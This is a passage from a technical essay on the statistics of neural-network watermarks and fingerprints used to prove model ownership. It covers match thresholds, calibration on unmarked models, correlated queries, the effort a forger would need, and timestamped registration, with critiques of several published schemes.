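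The lower threshold of 14 matches is safe only for some signatures. The calculation sets the expected number of matches to ten, which assumes that each class appears equally often among the labels. But a model that gives nearly every random input the same answer will match about as often as that answer appears in the signature. Such a model is very unlikely to reach 14 matches if its answer appears ten times, but it passes almost every time, even unmarked, if the answer appears 15 times. In a random signature of 100 digits, a given digit appears at least 14 times with a probability of 12%. If nobody has checked how often each digit appears in the signature, the threshold therefore gives about 3 bits of evidence instead of 23.

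The normal curve is also unreliable this far from the average. For evenly spread labels, Choi and colleagues list a probability of 2.45 × 10<sup>−12</sup> for 14 or more matches. With one class at 99.6%, a direct calculation gives between 4 and 8 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, which only just meets their target. The verifier can still use measured class probabilities, but has to combine them with the labels in the signature and calculate the tail probability exactly. Without that information, 29 is the safer threshold.

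### Calibrating on unmarked language models

Language models have no default match rate like 1/*c* because their answers can be any text. An unmarked model will almost never produce a specific long random string, but it may often produce a common word or phrase.

Even when a question has only a few possible answers, an unmarked model's match rate can differ from chance. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* uses multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. The owner chooses an answer that the protected model considers unlikely, then optimises a piece of text that makes the model choose it. Unrelated models gave the chosen answer between 0% and 35% of the time. They averaged 10% on the questions made for one version of Qwen3 and 31% on those made for another, so the 25% expected from random guessing would have been too high for the first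 set and too low for the second.

On the second set, five of the seven unrelated models matched on exactly 6 of 20 questions and the other two on 7. If each model had matched at random, the counts would have varied by about two in either direction. Probably almost any model gives the chosen answer to the same few questions, or the models choose the same letter when a prompt confuses them. The optimised text can itself cause these shared matches, since the paper found that pushing the protected model very strongly towards an answer also pushed unrelated models towards it.

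The tester therefore has to measure *p*<sub>0</sub> by running the verification procedure on models known to be unmarked, counting the matches, and calculating an upper confidence limit on the match rate. The tester uses that limit to set the threshold before querying any suspect model. The observed rate alone is not enough, because a small sample can easily contain no matches even when the true rate is a few percent.

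The usual upper limit is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. It is the match rate at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would occur with only a small probability β. For *x* matches in *n* calibration responses, it is the value of *p* that solves

Σ<sub>j = 0 to x</sub> C(*n*, *j*) · *p*<sup>j</sup> · (1 − *p*)<sup>n − j</sup> = β.

If there were no matches, only the term (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> remains, and the limit is 1 − β<sup>1/n</sup>. At 95% confidence (β = 0.05), this is roughly 3/*n*.

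Sun and colleagues use this method for PROSE, their scheme that marks a model through the sentence structure of its conclusions. They asked three unmarked models 100 maths questions each and found no matches. The limit on each model's match rate is therefore 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup>, or 2.95%. They did not pool the 300 responses, which would have lowered the limit to 0.99%, because pooling assumes that all three models have the same match rate.

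They then chose 100 verification queries and a false-pass rate of at most one in 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives the threshold

⌈*k* *p*<sub>0</sub> + √((*k*/2) ln(1/α))⌉ = ⌈2.95 + 18.58⌉ = 22,

where α is the permitted false-pass rate and the brackets mean rounding up. (The appendix accepts 22 matches, while the main text requires more than 22.)

The exact binomial sum gives a much lower threshold. With *p*<sub>0</sub> = 2.95%, an unmarked model has a 0.29% chance of reaching nine matches and a 0.077% chance of reaching ten, so ten matches are enough to meet the 10-bit target. The exact probability of reaching 22 matches is 1.7 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, or 42 bits.

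The higher threshold caused no missed detections in PROSE's main experiments. Sun and colleagues tested three marked models under 19 conditions each, including pruning, lower numerical precision and paraphrased questions, and detected the mark in all 57 cases. Without modifications, the models matched on 96 to 100 of the 100 questions. The mark also survived further training on four datasets. A student model trained on 1,000 of a marked model's answers, only 50 of them to maths questions, matched 57 times. When none of the 1,000 answers concerned maths, the student failed the test.

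The evidence on false passes is much weaker. None of the three unmarked models passed, but the same models had already shown no matches during calibration, so this result adds no new evidence. The calibration also applies only to the matching procedure it used. In PROSE, a language model judges whether a conclusion has one of the private structures, and replacing that judge could change *p*<sub>0</sub>. A version for medical questions has different structures and needs its own calibration.

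### How much evidence the calibration supports

More calibration responses lower the limit on *p*<sub>0</sub>, which lowers the threshold. The table assumes that no calibration responses matched, the responses are independent, and the ownership test uses 100 queries.

| Calibration responses | 95% upper limit on *p*<sub>0</sub> | Matches for a 1-in-1,000 risk | Matches for a nominal 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
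| 100 | 2.95% | 10 | 29 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 6 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 4 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2 | 9 |

The last column is nominal because the 64 bits depend on a 95% limit, which can lie below the true rate in up to one calibration in 20. If the true rate were 5%, for example, about one calibration in 170 would still have no match in its 100 responses. A result of 29 matches would then be worth 47 bits, but using the 2.95% limit would give 67.

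A 64-bit claim needs an equally strict confidence level. Setting β to 2<sup>−64</sup> raises the upper limit on *p*<sub>0</sub> from 2.95% to 36% and the threshold from 29 matches to 81. The unmodified PROSE models would still pass, but the student with 57 matches would not. A report that combines 100 calibration responses, a 95% limit and a threshold of 29 therefore cannot support a 64-bit claim.

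A larger problem is that the 300 calibration responses for PROSE come from only three models, two of them from the same family, so they give little information about how much the match rate varies among other models. On its own, the fact that none of the three passed gives a 95% upper limit of 63% on the share of unmarked models that would pass. That limit is too pessimistic, since none of them came close to 22 matches, but asking the same models another thousand questions would not show how a fourth model behaves.

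Even a large test set can give weak evidence about the false-positive rate if its models are related. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, tested a fingerprint of Llama-3-8B on 373 further-trained versions of other models and found no false positives when using only the models' outputs. If the 373 were independent, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be 0.8%. But they all descend from four base models, so they give weaker evidence about models built on a fifth base model than 373 independent models would.

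### Correlated queries

The binomial sum assumes that a match on one query doesn't make a match on another more likely. This assumption can fail with PROSE, whose example conclusions include "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42." An unmarked model that happens to end maths answers this way would probably match on most of the 100 questions. The calculation would then treat one habit of the model as dozens of independent coincidences.

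If every pair of queries has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the number of matches is 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent queries. The test is then about as informative as one with

*k*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent queries. Even a small correlation matters when *k* is large, and adding queries can never raise *k*<sub>eff</sub> above 1/ρ. This number is only a guide to the variance. It doesn't give the exact probability of a rare result.

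Hu and colleagues publish enough data to estimate the effect for LLMPrint, their fingerprinting method. The owner picks 300 pairs of words, such as two animals or two colours. For each pair, an optimised prompt makes the protected model slightly more likely to begin its answer with one word than the other. Each pair gives one bit, which records the more likely word, and the verifier counts how many of the 300 bits the suspect model shares.

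Unmarked models disagreed with the Llama-3-8B string on 86% of the bits on average, so assuming a rate of one half would have been wrong here too. The standard deviation across models was 7.5 percentage points. If the 300 bits were independent and every model had the same rate, it would have been about 2.0 points. The variance is therefore nearly 14 times what the binomial formula predicts, although this corresponds to a correlation of only 4% between bits. The disagreement rate varies as much as it would with about 22 independent bits.

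LLMPrint sets its threshold from the variation between models instead of the binomial formula. Hu and colleagues measure the agreement of 13 unmarked models and place the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the average, which gives a 5% false positive rate if agreement is normally distributed. For the Llama string, with the average and spread above, the threshold is about 80 of 300 bits. A binomial calculation would count that much agreement as 26 bits of evidence, but the variation between models supports only about 4.

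This is the better approach, but 13 models are too few for a strict threshold. Their average and standard deviation are uncertain, so a threshold set for a 5% error rate actually gives about 7%. If 13 models had the spread given above, a 64-bit threshold would have to be about 120 standard deviations above the average, even if agreement rates followed a normal curve exactly. Agreement on all 300 bits is only 11 standard deviations above the average, so even a perfect match would fail.

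Correlation also changes the comparison between the two PROSE thresholds. Suppose unmarked models match 2.95% of the time on average, but their individual rates vary enough to produce a correlation of 5%. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for varying probabilities, a threshold of ten gives false passes 7.6% of the time, compared with 0.08% without correlation. A threshold of 22 gives 0.5%, which is much closer to the 0.1% target but still above it. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes independence, but its looseness provides some protection here.

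*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting* notes that queries from the same model, template and dataset can be correlated. It recommends using an effective sample size or resampling whole groups of questions to see how much the score varies. Its 20 queries come from four subjects with five questions each, so resampling by subject would give only a rough estimate of that variation.

### Decision rules for language models

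Published fingerprints differ widely in how many matches they require. Instructional Fingerprinting trains a model to give one secret response to several odd prompts, and accepts a claim if any of eight queries returns that response. Scalable Fingerprinting trains a model to give unlikely answers to 1,024 questions. The table compares these rules, as Sun and colleagues describe them, with those of the schemes above. The last column assumes independent queries and a chance match rate of 1%.

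| Scheme | Queries | Matches required | False passes if *p*<sub>0</sub> = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 8 | 1 | 7.7% |
| *Chain & Hash* | 10 | 2 | 0.43% |
| PROSE | 100 | 22 | about 3 × 10<sup>−23</sup> |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | 1,024 | 401 | below 2<sup>−1,600</sup> |
| Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting | 20 | no fixed number | – |
| LLMPrint | 300 prompts | set from 13 unmarked models | – |

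The first figure is 1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup>, the chance that at least one of eight queries matches. If a single match is enough to pass, keeping false passes below one in 1,000 requires a *p*<sub>0</sub> of at most 0.0125%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 24,000 calibration responses without a match. The real rate may well be that low, since little would lead an unmarked model to produce the secret response.

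The loose rule can detect a badly damaged mark. Sun and colleagues further trained four copies of a model with this fingerprint, each on a different dataset. One copy then returned the secret response to two of eight queries, two copies returned it to one query each, and the last never returned it. Requiring two matches would reduce the false-pass rate in the table from 7.7% to 0.27%, but would miss two of the three copies that the loose rule detects.

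Scalable Fingerprinting instead overestimates how often an unmarked model matches. Its formula allows for a chance match rate of one third, because the owner draws each answer from three candidates. Someone who knew the candidates could guess right that often, but the unmarked models in Sun and colleagues' tests matched on none of the 1,024 questions. Calibrating on one such result would lower the threshold from 401 matches to 11 for the same one-in-1,000 risk. At the threshold of 401, a marked model that had lost a fifth of its weights failed with about 362 matches.

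*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting* recommends fixing the threshold in advance, if possible by calibrating it on a separate set of unrelated models, but doesn't give a value. It mainly reports the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. The AUC was 1.0 for three of the four protected models, meaning that every derived model tested scored higher than every unrelated one. But a judge usually has only one suspect model, and needs a threshold to decide whether its score counts as a match.

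The base version of Qwen3-1.7B had one of the perfect results, as every derived model matched on at least 8 of 20 questions and no unrelated model matched on more than 7. But if *p*<sub>0</sub> is 35%, keeping an unrelated model's chance of passing below one in 1,000 requires 15 matches, and only 7 of the 13 derived models listed reach that number. Two of the other protected models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, matched on only 13 and 12 of their own questions, so they would fail this threshold even unmodified. More questions would help if they are not strongly correlated.

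Some schemes measure similarity instead of counting exact matches. In *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the judge encodes a sentence with a secret key and measures how closely the suspect's output resembles the original using BLEU, which compares short sequences of words. The paper tests different cut-offs on 100 outputs from a fingerprinted model and 100 from the same model without the fingerprint. If none of the 100 unmarked outputs exceeds the chosen cut-off, the upper limit on *p*<sub>0</sub> is again 2.95%. A decision based on one sentence then has about 5 bits of support, and only for models similar to the one used for calibration.

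## Key length and the search for a key that fits

The error rates calculated so far apply to one key, drawn at random and tested once. A forger who has a copy of the model can test millions of keys in private and show the judge only one that passes. The forger's chance of finding such a key depends on how rarely keys pass and how much computation each test takes.

### Two lengths that are easy to confuse

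The key is the secret from which the owner derives the triggers, their labels or the positions of the mark. The signature is the message the mark carries. Both are strings of bits, and a paper can easily report the length of one when the length of the other matters.

A key of *L* bits limits the evidence to *L* bits, however many queries the verifier makes. A random guess matches the owner's key with probability 2<sup>−L</sup>, and a forger who guesses it does exactly as well as the owner. Suppose an owner derives 100 triggers and their labels for a ten-class model from a 32-bit seed. If all 100 labels match, the binomial sum gives 332 bits, but a forger who knows the algorithm can find the owner's seed by trying at most 4.3 billion possibilities. Adding triggers doesn't help, because the number of seeds stays the same.

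A long key can't make up for a weak test either. *TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022) describes a white-box mark that adds a faint pseudorandom pattern to a model's weights for every bit it stores. A 512-bit key generates the patterns, and the signature is either a 152-bit line of text or a one-kilobyte image. A forger can use any key that passes the test, which accepts a claim when 90% of the signature bits match, or 137 of 152 for the text. If each bit has an even chance of matching, a random key passes with a probability of about 2<sup>−84</sup>. The paper argues that a forger would have to guess the owner's key, and puts the chance at 2<sup>−256</sup> for a typical 256-bit key.

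Pagnotta and colleagues also suggest that a match above 58% could be reasonable proof. A random key would match the 152-bit text that closely about 2% of the time. For the one-kilobyte image, the chance would be roughly 1 in 2^150.

Their scheme can also be forged without any guessing. The verifier subtracts a stored copy of the unmarked weights from the suspect's weights and looks for the patterns in the difference. A thief can choose any key and message, compute the patterns, subtract them from the stolen weights and present the result as the "original". The difference between the stolen model and this fake original contains the thief's message perfectly. Adding a mark hardly affects accuracy, so subtracting one that was never there probably won't either, and the fake original should work as a model.

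Comparing the two originals doesn't settle the dispute. The thief's original still contains the owner's mark, but the owner's original also appears to contain the thief's, because the verifier finds the thief's patterns after subtracting the fake original from it. Pagnotta and colleagues advise owners to register the copyright when they insert the mark, and only the registration date would help here.

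### The bound for many tries

If each key passes with probability *p* and a forger tries *N* independent keys, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>. The forger therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup> ≤ *Np*.

The forger's chance of success after *N* tries is at most *Np*, even if the tries are not independent, because the chance that at least one try succeeds never exceeds the sum of the chances for each try. Trying *N* keys reduces the owner's security by log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. After 1/*p* independent tries, the forger has about a 63% chance of success.

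The signature's length has little effect on the search for a key that fits if the threshold allows more errors as the signature grows. *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021) introduced GradSigns, which stores a signature in a model's input gradients. These measure how much the model's error changes when one pixel changes slightly. A key matrix turns the average gradients at secret pixels into bits. Aramoon and colleagues set the permitted chance of an accidental match at 0.3% for all three signature lengths they tested.

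| Signature | Matches required | Errors tolerated | Chance that a random key passes | Average tries for a forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 14 | 12.5% | 0.21% | about 480 |
| 32 bits | 25 | 22% | 0.11% | about 950 |
| 64 bits | 44 | 31% | 0.18% | about 540 |

All three tests provide between 9 and 10 bits of protection. The longer signatures tolerate more damage, but they are no harder to forge.

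Aramoon and colleagues recommend that owners produce the signature and key matrix by hashing a meaningful message that contains their identity. They argue that a forger who finds a passing pair could not also show that it came from such a message. But a forger can start with a message and vary its wording. A statement of ownership with ten places where either of two wordings would do has 1,024 versions, each with its own signature and matrix. After measuring the gradients once, the forger can check every version with simple multiplication, and at least one will probably pass.

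A stricter threshold would prevent this. When Aramoon and colleagues fine-tuned their models on deliberately misleading images, the 64-bit signatures lost at most five bits. Requiring 59 matches instead of 44 would provide 41 bits of protection, although a real copy would then fail the test if it lost more than five bits.

### Fitting a matrix to frozen weights

A forger who can adjust a key can fit it to the model instead of searching at random. In Uchida and colleagues' white-box scheme, the owner trains the weights to fit a fixed secret matrix. It is much easier for a forger to leave the weights alone and change the matrix, because each row affects only one bit.

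Fan and colleagues showed that optimisation works, but the forger doesn't need it. Each bit depends only on the sign of a weighted sum, so reversing the sign of every number in a matrix row reverses that row's bit. The forger can draw a random matrix, extract the bits and reverse each row that gives the wrong one, which is about 128 rows for 256 bits. If the matrix entries follow a symmetric distribution, such as a normal curve centred on zero, the reversed rows look exactly as random as the others, so a judge can't detect the forgery by examining the matrix.

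Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, tested the optimisation attack on two image classifiers. The forged key matched 100% of the bits in both Uchida and colleagues' scheme and a later variant that takes a majority vote over several noisy readings.

Their own scheme, NeuralMark, prevents the forger from choosing the matrix and the signature separately. It works as follows:

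1. The owner draws a random key matrix *K* and hashes it to get the *n*-bit signature *b*.
2. The owner lists the weights of one layer, repeats *b* along the list and keeps only the weights next to a 1. Repeating this step four times leaves about a sixteenth of the weights.
3. The owner averages neighbouring weights to get a shorter list, multiplies it by *K* and trains the model until the resulting bits equal *b*.

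The verifier repeats the extraction and accepts the claim if enough bits match and *b* is the hash of *K*. Reversing a row no longer works, because any change to *K* changes about half the bits of *b*. Gradient methods also fail, because an attacker can't tell from the hash which small change would bring the signature closer to a match.

Yao and colleagues assume that a forger can then do no better than flip a coin for each bit. The chance of matching at least a share ρ of *n* bits is the binomial tail with *p*<sub>0</sub> = 1/2:

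*P* ≤ 2<sup>−n</sup> · Σ<sub>i = 0 to n − ⌈ρn⌉</sub> C(*n*, *i*).

For 256 bits, the paper sets the threshold at 88.28% and states that a forgery has a probability below 2<sup>−128</sup>. That threshold is 226 matches, for which the sum gives 2<sup>−126.1</sup>. It should be 227 matches, or 88.67%, for which the sum gives 2<sup>−129.0</sup>. The error is harmless in practice, since even with a search of 2<sup>60</sup> matrices, the probability of finding one that fits would be about 2<sup>−66</sup>.

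The forgery experiment is less informative than the formula. Ten random signatures were compared with each marked model, and the average match rates were 48.56% and 49.41%, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. Ten random tries are too few to test a probability of 2<sup>−126</sup>, and they don't represent a forger who looks for weaknesses in the scheme.

The proof may be weak because it treats the extracted bits as independent of *b*, even though *b* selects the weights that the matrix reads. A forger who knows the weights could look for a matrix whose output tends to agree with whichever signature is used to select them, and so start above 50% agreement. It is unclear whether this could produce close to 227 matches.

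### ROSE and the forger's workload

Trigger sets need a similar connection between the key and the labels. *ROSE* (Kallas and Furon, 2022) builds this connection in three levels. At every level, the owner picks *s* training images as triggers, gives them labels derived from a secret key and trains the model on them. With *c* classes, a random key matches each label with probability 1/*c*, so the rarity *R* is the same at all three levels, but the forger's work differs greatly between them.

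At level 0, a random number generator seeded with the key produces the labels. The forger picks some images and a key, generates the labels and alters each image slightly until the model returns the label generated for it. Kallas and Furon assume about 100 steps per image, each requiring as much computation as two runs of the model, so 40 triggers take the equivalent of 8,000 runs. Doubling the rarity only about doubles the computation.

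At level 1, each label is a keyed hash of its own image, so altering an image also changes its label. The forger can still avoid repeating the whole attack about *c* times per image, because changing the lowest bit of one pixel gives a completely new hash but almost never changes the model's answer. The forger first makes the model return some class, then changes pixel bits until the hash gives the same class. With ten classes, this adds about ten hashes per image, or 400 for the whole set, so level 1 is hardly more secure than level 0.

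At level 2, the owner hashes all the images together and uses the result to generate all the labels. Changing one pixel bit in one image now redraws every label, so the forger can't fix the triggers one at a time. Each redraw produces enough matches with probability 2<sup>−R</sup>, and the expected work is

*W* = *s*(2*t* · ω<sub>F</sub> + 2<sup>R</sup> · ω<sub>H</sub>),

where *t* is the number of steps per image, ω<sub>F</sub> is the cost of one model run and ω<sub>H</sub> the cost of one hash. The forger's work now doubles with every extra bit of rarity.

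The factor *s* in front of the hashes overstates the work the search requires. Common hash functions process their input from start to finish, so a forger who changes only the last few bytes can save the intermediate result and reuse it for every try. A judge should therefore count 2<sup>R</sup> tries, without multiplying by the number of images.

Kallas and Furon give 50 bits as an example of a result rare enough to support an ownership claim. In their pruning experiments, they accept 20 bits, which they say a forger would need dozens of millions of hashes to reach. The table shows how long a search would take at a billion tries per second and how many triggers must match, with ten classes, to reach each level of rarity.

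| Rarity | Matches required from 40, 64 and 128 triggers | Search time at a billion tries per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 16, 21 and 32 | about a millisecond |
| 50 bits | 25, 32 and 47 | 13 days |
| 64 bits | 29, 37 and 53 | 585 years |
| 80 bits | 32, 41 and 59 | 38 million years |

Fifty bits are more than enough to guard against an accidental match, but a thousand machines at this speed would finish a deliberate search in about 19 minutes. The search would take them about seven months at 64 bits, which may still be worthwhile for an expensive model, and 38,000 years at 80 bits.

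The marked models in Kallas and Furon's tests mostly exceeded that level. The tests used 40, 64 or 128 triggers on four image classification tasks. The lowest match rate without an attack was 82.5%, for 40 triggers on handwritten digits. The paper's text gives 97 bits for this result, but its tables give 86, which agrees with the exact sum for 33 matches. Further training and storing the weights at lower precision had little effect on any of the models.

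Compressing the images before classification did more damage. On CIFAR-10, the strongest JPEG compression reduced the match rate to 82.5% with 40 triggers, 65.6% with 64 and 57.8% with 128. These results have rarities of 86, 86 and 131 bits, so increasing the number of triggers from 40 to 64 added no evidence. With 64 triggers, the lowest count at any compression level was 41 matches, worth about 83 bits. Compression also reduced accuracy by up to about six percentage points, so a thief could lose noticeable accuracy without removing the evidence.

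Pruning was the only attack that removed the mark, and models pruned heavily enough to lose it were no longer useful. This conclusion depends on the 20-bit threshold, though. With a threshold of 80 bits, a pruned model could escape detection while keeping more of its accuracy.

### When the forger chooses what goes into the hash

ChainMarks derives its noise-like trigger images from a hash chain. The owner hashes a secret seed to get trigger *B*<sub>L</sub>, hashes that to get *B*<sub>L−1</sub>, and continues down to *B*<sub>1</sub>. To reveal the first 20 triggers, the owner only needs to hand over *B*<sub>20</sub>. The verifier can compute the other 19 from it but can't work backwards to *B*<sub>21</sub>, so the owner can use the remaining triggers in a later dispute.

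The chain stops a forger from adjusting the triggers, because an altered image is no longer the hash of the next one. The number of guesses a forger needs depends on the threshold. Choi and colleagues conclude that guessing is the only attack left and would take an exponential number of tries, but they recommend a chance of accidental success between one in 100 and one in a million, and use one in 100 for their attack tests. A forger needs about 100 seeds on average at one in 100, and about a million seeds and up to 100 million model runs at one in a million. A computer that classifies 10,000 small images per second would need less than three hours for those runs.

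A forger who can influence the signature doesn't need even this search. Choi and colleagues say that the signature, whose digits serve as the labels, could be a hash of the owner's name. Their ten-class model gives nearly all random inputs the same answer, so a forger can generate triggers from any seed and look for a name whose hash contains the digit for that answer often enough.

About 12% of random signatures would reach the threshold of 14 matches, so the forger would need to try only about eight variations of a name. The stricter threshold of 29 would raise this to about ten million, which is still a trivial number of hashes to compute. The scheme needs a signature that the claimant can't choose, such as one based on an identifier that a registry assigned before the dispute.

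*Chain & Hash*, by Russinovich and colleagues, has the same problem when the threshold is low. It works with either random or natural-language questions, and its joint hash resembles level 2 of ROSE, but its test requires only two matches out of ten.

Suppose a forger asks a stolen model ten questions and includes its answers in the list of 256. Replacing an unused answer in the list changes the hash, so it selects ten new answers without affecting what the model says. Each selected answer has a 1/256 chance of being the one the model gave. At least two of the ten will match with a probability of 0.067%, so about 1,500 lists are enough on average. The forger doesn't need to query the model again during this search. Requiring nine matches would provide about 69 bits of protection and eight about 58, but the fingerprint would then have to survive almost undamaged. (The judge must also check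 that all 256 answers are different, or the forger could fill the list with copies of one answer.)

### A forgery problem that is NP-hard

Some schemes rely on computational difficulty instead of rarity. *Watermarking Decision Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether a value is below 5, and outputs one of two classes. The signature has one bit per tree. A tree with a 0 must classify every trigger correctly, and a tree with a 1 must classify every trigger wrongly. The verifier therefore needs each tree's output, not only the majority vote.

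A forger who picks a fake signature must find inputs that each tree classifies correctly or incorrectly, as the signature requires. Calzavara and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for solving it would also solve every problem in the class NP quickly. They start from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each containing up to three variables. They turn each condition into a small tree that outputs +1 exactly when the condition is true. An input for which every tree outputs +1 therefore satisfies every condition, so any fast method of forging would also solve 3SAT quickly.

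This proof shows only that, unless P = NP, no fast method can forge a key for every forest. A forger only needs to succeed on one, and a method could still exist that quickly forges keys for 99% of the forests people actually train. The proof also gives no value of *p* for the many-tries bound, and it doesn't show how the difficulty grows when the owner adds a trigger or a tree.

In experiments, the difficulty of forging a trigger set varied widely between forests. Calzavara and colleagues generated ten random signatures per dataset and used Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, to look for matching inputs close to real ones. On a breast cancer dataset, the forged trigger set reached at most 14% of the size of the genuine one, even when each feature could change by 90% of its range. On another dataset, with larger trees, the solver took more than four hours for a single signature even with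 a limit of 30%. But on images of the digits 2 and 6, it produced full-size trigger sets once pixels could change by 70% of their range.

Those forged images were blurry, and an unmarked forest classified only 62% of them correctly, compared with 99% of the genuine triggers. A judge could probably have noticed the difference, but the protection would then come from inspecting the images, since the solver had already overcome the computational difficulty.

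The theorem also assumes that the signature is fixed in advance. A forger who can choose the signature can take any image, record which trees misclassify it and present that record as the signature. Changes too small to cross any tree's dividing values leave all the answers the same, so near-copies of the image can serve as the other triggers. This forgery requires no solver. To prevent it, the judge must insist on clearly different images and a signature that the claimant could not choose freely.

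### Recovering an identity instead of checking one

A verifier who reads an unknown signature from a mark needs more evidence than one who checks for a signature specified in advance. *Synchronization-Free Algebraic Fingerprints for Large Language Models* (Janas, Pieprzyk and Morawiecki, 2026) gives a simple formula for the difference. Its method marks generated text rather than the model, but the counting argument applies to both.

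They represent an *n*-bit identity as a polynomial whose coefficients are its bits:

*f*(*x*) = *s*<sub>0</sub> + *s*<sub>1</sub>*x* + … + *s*<sub>n−1</sub>*x*<sup>n−1</sup>,

with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a keyed hash chooses a value of *x*. The generator evaluates *f*(*x*) and favours one half of its vocabulary for the next token if the result is even and the other half if it is odd. A detector with the key can recompute each *x* and read one bit from each pair of neighbouring tokens. Since each pair works on its own, moving a sentence doesn't disturb the bits inside it.

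A wrong identity agrees with each observed bit with probability 1/2. After *n* + *s* independent bits, it agrees with all of them with probability 2<sup>−(n + s)</sup>. There are fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> wrong identities, so the chance that any of them fits is below

2<sup>n</sup> · 2<sup>−(n + s)</sup> = 2<sup>−s</sup>.

This is the many-tries bound with *N* = 2<sup>n</sup>, since the detector effectively tries every possible identity. The first *n* observations only offset these 2<sup>n</sup> tries, and the other *s* provide the evidence. A 32-bit identity and a failure probability of 2<sup>−64</sup> therefore require 96 error-free bits. If the claimant named the identity beforehand, 64 would be enough.

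The bits must also be independent. As Janas and colleagues acknowledge, two pairs that begin with the same token use the same *x* and so carry the same bit. Fifty occurrences of "the" therefore do not provide 50 independent observations. Hashing two tokens together reduces the repetition, but an edit to one token then affects more of the mark.

Their estimates for edited text are too optimistic because they assume that *n* correct bits are enough and that the detector knows which bits are correct. For a 32-bit identity with a 0.1% error rate, they list 33 observations and a success rate of 99.95%. But by their own counting argument, an average of 0.5 wrong identities would fit even 33 correct bits. With 30% errors, they list 57 observations. At that error rate, each observation carries only about 0.12 bits of information, so 57 carry less than 7 bits, far fewer than the 32 needed to identify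 one of four billion possibilities.

### What longer signatures cost

Embedding a signature has little effect on accuracy at the lengths researchers have tested. Yao and colleagues embedded signatures from 64 to 2,048 bits in the same type of image classifier. Accuracy varied between 75.84% and 76.51% with no clear trend, compared with 76.23% for the unmarked model. All the signatures were fully readable, but the attack experiments used 256 bits, so they don't show whether a 2,048-bit signature would survive equally well.

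Trigger sets show a slightly clearer effect. In Kallas and Furon's tests on handwritten digits, accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points with 40 triggers, 0.18 with 64 and 0.24 with 128. Their largest loss on any task was 0.9 points. For decision trees, accuracy depends on the number of 1s in the signature as well as its length, because every 1 forces a tree to make mistakes. Calzavara and colleagues measured a loss of up to about two points as the share of 1s grew.

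TATTOOED gives each bit its own random pattern and adds all the patterns to the same weights. Error correction doubles its 152-bit text to 304 bits, and another 200 bits help the verifier estimate the noise, for a total of 504. The typical change to a weight grows with the square root of the number of patterns, so the one-kilobyte image changes the weights nearly six times as much as the text does at the same strength. The owner can reduce the strength to protect accuracy, but that makes each bit easier to lose. Larger changes may also make the mark easier to detect.

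NeuralMark's filter has a similar trade-off even when the signature length stays the same. Each round halves the number of weights available for averaging, and averaging protects the mark. When Yao and colleagues set 80% of the layer's weights to zero, the match rate was 99.21% with averaging and 69.92% without it. After an aggressive attempt to overwrite the mark, 94.92% of the bits survived with six rounds of filtering, compared with 92.18% with four and 89.84% with eight.

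In black-box tests, a longer signature can also require many more queries. GradSigns must slightly change each secret pixel separately in every test image. On a face recognition task with 20 test images, this takes 1,300 queries for a 16-bit signature and 2,580 for a 32-bit or 64-bit one, since both of the longer signatures use 128 pixels. The 64-bit signature still needs about 40 queries per bit.

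## False claims prepared before the accused model exists

To prepare a false claim, the accuser registers a trigger set before the accused model exists, choosing one that almost any competent model for the task would pass. The commitment is then valid and predates the model, even though the developer copied nothing.

### What a registration proves

To register a claim, an owner computes a commitment and has a trusted third party timestamp it. In the version that Liu and colleagues define, the commitment covers the owner's identity, the owner's model, the triggers and their labels. In a dispute, the judge checks that:

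1. the accuser's own model passes the test;
2. the suspect model passes it too;
3. the commitment opens to the material the accuser presents;
4. the commitment is older than the suspect's own registration, if there is one.

*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar commitment for spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses instead of continuous values. Its white-box mark stores each bit in the internal state of one unit at one moment while the network processes a secret input. Before release, the owner hashes the key together with the owner's identity, a release identifier and a hash of the marked model file, then sends the result to an outside timestamp service.

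Registration stops forgeries that require the finished model, if the owner registers before releasing it. These include fitted keys, second marks, and claims by a thief who has recovered the owner's own triggers. MeMark needs this protection as much as earlier white-box marks do. On an unmarked network, a random key matched 13 of 32 bits, but a key matched all 32 when Riaño and colleagues chose its positions and bit values after inspecting the network.

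The protection depends on which date the judge uses for the suspect model. Liu and colleagues compare registration dates, so a developer who never registered has no date to compare with the accuser's. They found that most published schemes don't require a timestamp, and they knew of no existing model that had one. Riaño and colleagues compare the accuser's commitment with the suspect model's release date. This rule is better because it also protects unregistered developers who can document when they released a model.

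### Registered claims multiplied by tested models

An accuser can register many keys and later present only the one that happens to match. If each random key passes on each unrelated model with probability *p*, and the accuser registers *N* keys and tests *M* models, the chance that at least one pair passes is at most

*N* · *M* · *p*.

The bound for many tries applies again, with one try for each pairing of *N* registered keys with *M* models. This subtracts log<sub>2</sub> *N* + log<sub>2</sub> *M* bits from the evidence. With a million keys and a thousand models, the reduction is about 30 bits, so a result with a rarity of 64 bits supports the claim with only about 34. The judge sees one key and one model, and can't tell from them how many other pairs failed.

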